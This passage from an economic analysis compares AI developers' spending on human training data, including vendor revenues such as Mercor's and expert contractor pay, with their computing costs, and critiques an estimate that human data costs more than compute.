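| Scale AI, 2024 | $870 million | Press report |
| Scale AI, 2025 | $2 billion | Company forecast in a press report |
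| Mercor, end of 2023 | $1 million, annualized | Analyst estimate |
| Mercor, end of 2024 | $35 million, annualized | Analyst estimate |
| Mercor, 2025 | $361 million | Calculated from a press report |
| Mercor, end of 2025 | $760 million, annualized | Analyst estimate |
| Mercor, first half of 2026 | $614 million | Press report on company documents |
| Mercor, June 2026 | $2 billion, annualized | Company statement |
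| Mercor, end of October 2026 | $3 billion, annualized | Analyst estimate |

Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The estimate is weak. It comes from two entrepreneurs who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers data labeling in general, with no separate amount for RL environments. Vendors can also sell the same standardized dataset to several buyers, so $500 million of sales may represent less human work than if every dataset were made to order.

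### What the workers receive

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney to help train AI models, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics, and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg findings reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advertised maximums are a poor guide to average pay. Experts make up only 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, so ordinary crowdwork continues.

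The range of pay has widened greatly. The labor for one Atari run in 2017 cost $36 at minimum wage, which would pay for about five and a half minutes of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour.

Developers pay more per hour than the workers receive. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting. At that rate, a developer pays $150 for an hour of work that earns the expert $100. The 50,000 expert judgments in the earlier example would cost $7.5 million instead of $5 million.

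If contractors earned $100 an hour on average, two-thirds of Mercor's half-year revenue, about $409 million, paid for roughly 4.1 million hours of work. That is about 4,000 people working full time for six months. One vendor therefore already supplies, in half a year, about 40% of the ten million expert hours that made judging every long episode look absurd in the earlier example, though developers use most of this labor for other things.

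Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. At a 46% margin, a developer would pay about $185 for an hour of work that pays the expert $100. Mercor could also raise its margin by selling fewer hours and more products that it can sell repeatedly. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a startup that builds RL environments.

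Because the experts are contractors, a developer doesn't have to keep paying them between projects, and the workers bear the risk that work will stop. Meta, for example, suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. A developer that hires new people for every project has to train them each time. This can also reduce quality, since the more experienced raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking trials were more accurate.

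### What computing costs

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The technology site TechSpot reports the exact research figure as $19.18 billion, up from $7.81 billion in 2024.

Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports from company documents that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending went to Microsoft, which the article describes as most likely the cost of training models. The remaining $8.59 billion covered all other research and development, including staff, data, and any computing from other suppliers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027.

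Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before a planned public offering. The filing lists $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), which draws on the same filing. Sacra reports that it cost another $9.863 billion in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to $18.8 billion.

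EconoTimes gives no separate figure for human data, so Anthropic's 2026 spending on it can't be compared directly with its spending on computing. The computing figure also includes the cost of answering customers' requests, which a fair comparison has to exclude because it isn't a training cost.

### The claim that people cost more than computers

Zhu and Kang concluded that human data, meaning the labels, answers and other training material that people produce, probably cost more than computing in 2024. They added up revenue estimates for vendors including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the computing costs of training six models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. The vendors' estimated revenue was about 3.1 times the computing total.

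They say their computing total covers only each model's final training run, which produced the released version. It excludes the cost of building data centers and of all earlier research, including failed runs and small experiments.

That choice makes the comparison uneven, because Zhu and Kang count all the data but only the computing for final runs. A year of vendor revenue includes payments for data used in experiments and in models that developers never released, as well as payments from customers outside the six companies. Google, for example, has long been a Scale AI customer, but none of the six models is Google's. An even comparison would include either all the data and all the research computing, or only the data and computing for the final runs.

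Changing only the computing total shows how much this matters. Scale AI's revenue was $870 million in 2024. Suppose the other vendors together earned the same amount, for a total of $1.74 billion. By Zhu and Kang's ratio, the six final runs would then have cost about $560 million. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used about $5 billion of computing for research and development that year. Vendor revenue would be 35% of that amount, and a smaller share of the research computing of all six companies. To exceed even OpenAI's research computing, the vendors would have needed more than $5 billion of revenue, nearly six times what Scale AI earned.

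Zhu and Kang report that data costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3, but the first figure probably doesn't describe the industry as a whole. They attribute most of the increase to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. But Mercor's annualized revenue was only about $35 million at the end of 2024, by Sacra's estimate, which is too little to have multiplied the whole industry's revenue by 88. The factor may instead be an average of the vendors' separate growth rates, in which a very small company can count as much as a large one.

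Zhu and Kang also give two examples of single models:

| Model | Training examples | Data cost at $100 each | Computing cost | Break-even price per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | $0.60 |

At $100 per example, data would cost 28 times as much as computing for MiniMax-M1 and 167 times as much for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Zhu and Kang note that data would still cost more at $10 per example. However, these prices are estimates of what people would charge to produce the examples, and a developer may get many of them for less. How the cost of data compares with that of computing depends almost entirely on which kind of example the developer needs. A human-checked pair of answers cost Liu and colleagues at most 70 cents, while an expert-written task usually costs at least $200.

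The computing costs in this table also cover very little. The $360 could only have paid to adjust a model that somebody had already trained at much greater expense. MiniMax, the Chinese company that made MiniMax-M1, spent $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI's analysis of its stock-market filing. The hypothetical $14 million for human data is about 10% of that.

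Zhu and Kang's ratio is more useful for a company that already has a good base model and a tested training method. Such a company can skip much of the experimentation, so expert data could well be its largest new expense. The ratio is much less informative about a leading developer, which has to pay for experiments to find out what works.

### One data budget, two answers

The Information reported that OpenAI expected its spending on acquiring training data to fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year toward the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*.

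The $500 million was probably for 2024, though the article doesn't specify the year. It cites estimated revenue of $4 billion for 2025, but TechSpot reports that OpenAI earned $13.07 billion that year and $3.7 billion in 2024, so the estimate was probably made in 2024. Some of the $500 million may have paid for licensed text rather than new human work.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's final training run took 10 to 50 trillion trillion calculations. If a chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, the run cost between $14 million and $69 million. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024 and released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $480 million.

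| OpenAI's computing | Cost | $500 million of data, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of GPT-4o | $14–69 million | 7 to 36 times as much |
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | about $480 million | about the same |
| All research and development computing, 2024 | $5 billion | one-tenth as much |
| All computing, including service to customers, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 7% as much |

The data budget can look enormous or minor depending on the figure it is compared with. The $5 billion figure is the most relevant for deciding whether human work is the main cost of developing AI at OpenAI, because both it and the data budget cover a whole year of work, including experiments. Neither figure is audited, though. Epoch AI's figures rely on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI spread certain research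 costs over two years.

OpenAI's forecast of falling data costs now looks doubtful, at least for the market as a whole. Mercor's revenue has grown many times over since 2024, and OpenAI is one of its top customers. OpenAI's own bill could still have fallen if it made more of its data internally.

### The most that people could have cost

We can also use a company's accounts to set an upper limit on what it paid for human judgment, by taking everything it spent apart from computing. The true figure must be lower, because this money also pays for offices, researchers and much else.

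| Company and period | Research computing | Maximum for human work | Maximum as a share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2.8 billion | 56% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion | $8.6 billion | 81% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion | 71% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $134 million | 94% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $120 million | 66% |

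For OpenAI, the maximum is its research and development spending minus computing costs. For the other companies, it is total spending minus the costs of research computing and running models for customers. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from filings for their January 2026 stock-market listings. Epoch AI took the Anthropic figures from press reports of the company's projections.

Human judgment could not have cost more than research computing in any of these cases, even if every employee had spent the whole year rating answers. This is stronger evidence than the vendor estimates because it doesn't require knowing how much data anybody bought. But it depends on how spending is classified. For example, Epoch AI counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training its models as computing. If that included a lot of purchased data, the computing cost would be lower and the maximum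 for human work higher.

For MiniMax and Z.ai, we can also subtract staff costs, which leaves $86 million for MiniMax (61% of its spending on research computing) and $48 million for Z.ai (26%). These amounts probably include any payments to outside data vendors, along with other expenses. If Forbes's estimate is right, the six largest Chinese labs spend an average of about $83 million a year with American vendors. That would be a substantial expense for a company the size of Z.ai, but much richer companies such as ByteDance may account for most of the total.

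### The ratio in 2026

Mercor's revenue from model developers was $559 million in the first half of 2026, about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing in those six months. Anthropic used 60% of its computing for research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. If that share held in 2026, its research computing cost about $5.4 billion in the first half of the year, and Mercor's revenue from model developers was about 10% of that.

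Including OpenAI lowers the share further. Half of OpenAI's planned training budget for 2026 is $16 billion, so the two companies' research computing would total about $21.4 billion for the half-year. Mercor is only one vendor, but even if model developers bought five times as much human data as Mercor sold them, the total would be $2.8 billion, or 13% of the two companies' research computing. Adding the computing budgets of Google, Meta and the other buyers would reduce the percentage again. This is a rough estimate because OpenAI may not spend its budget evenly over the year.

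However, spending on human work may be growing as fast as spending on computing. Mercor's annualized revenue roughly quadrupled between the end of 2025 and the end of October 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing was 4.3 times as high in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Mercor may have won some of its new business from other vendors, in which case total spending on human data grew more slowly than Mercor's revenue. It's hard to say how much more slowly without 2026 revenue figures for Surge AI and Scale AI.

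### How much of this is alignment work?

Vendor revenue includes a lot of work that has little to do with alignment. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that AI labs want models that do "economically valuable work". In one Mercor demonstration, reported by EconoTimes, the company's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for training a version of the Chinese model Qwen. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At the usual market price of $200 to $2,000 per task, the training set would have cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million, presumably nearly all of it to make the model more capable.

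We can estimate alignment's share with the narrow and broad counts described earlier for expert-written tasks. Two-thirds of Mercor's $559 million from model developers is about $373 million in workers' pay. If 7% of that went to harmlessness, as in DeepSeek's list of questions, alignment work would account for $26 million. Adding half of the rest, for preventing cheating, gives about $200 million, and counting everything gives $373 million. These amounts equal between 0.5% and 7% of Anthropic's estimated spending on research computing for the same six months, though Mercor sold to many developers. The 7% share for harmlessness comes from a single Chinese model, so the $26 million estimate mainly shows how much the definition of alignment matters.

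Vendor revenue also leaves out work that developers' own employees do, such as writing principles, building RL environments, investigating strange behavior and testing models before release. If a developer has 500 people doing such work at $350,000 a year, the midpoint of the salary range Mechanize advertises for its engineers, their salaries come to $175 million a year. That could exceed what the developer pays outsiders for alignment work.

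Users provide labels without pay. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to TechSpot. If 1% of them rated one answer a week, OpenAI would receive 468 million ratings a year, over 300 times as many as the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. At three seconds per rating and $20 an hour, the users' time would be worth $7.8 million. Leaving out these ratings therefore hardly changes the estimate of what human judgment costs, even though they could outnumber all the labels a developer pays for.
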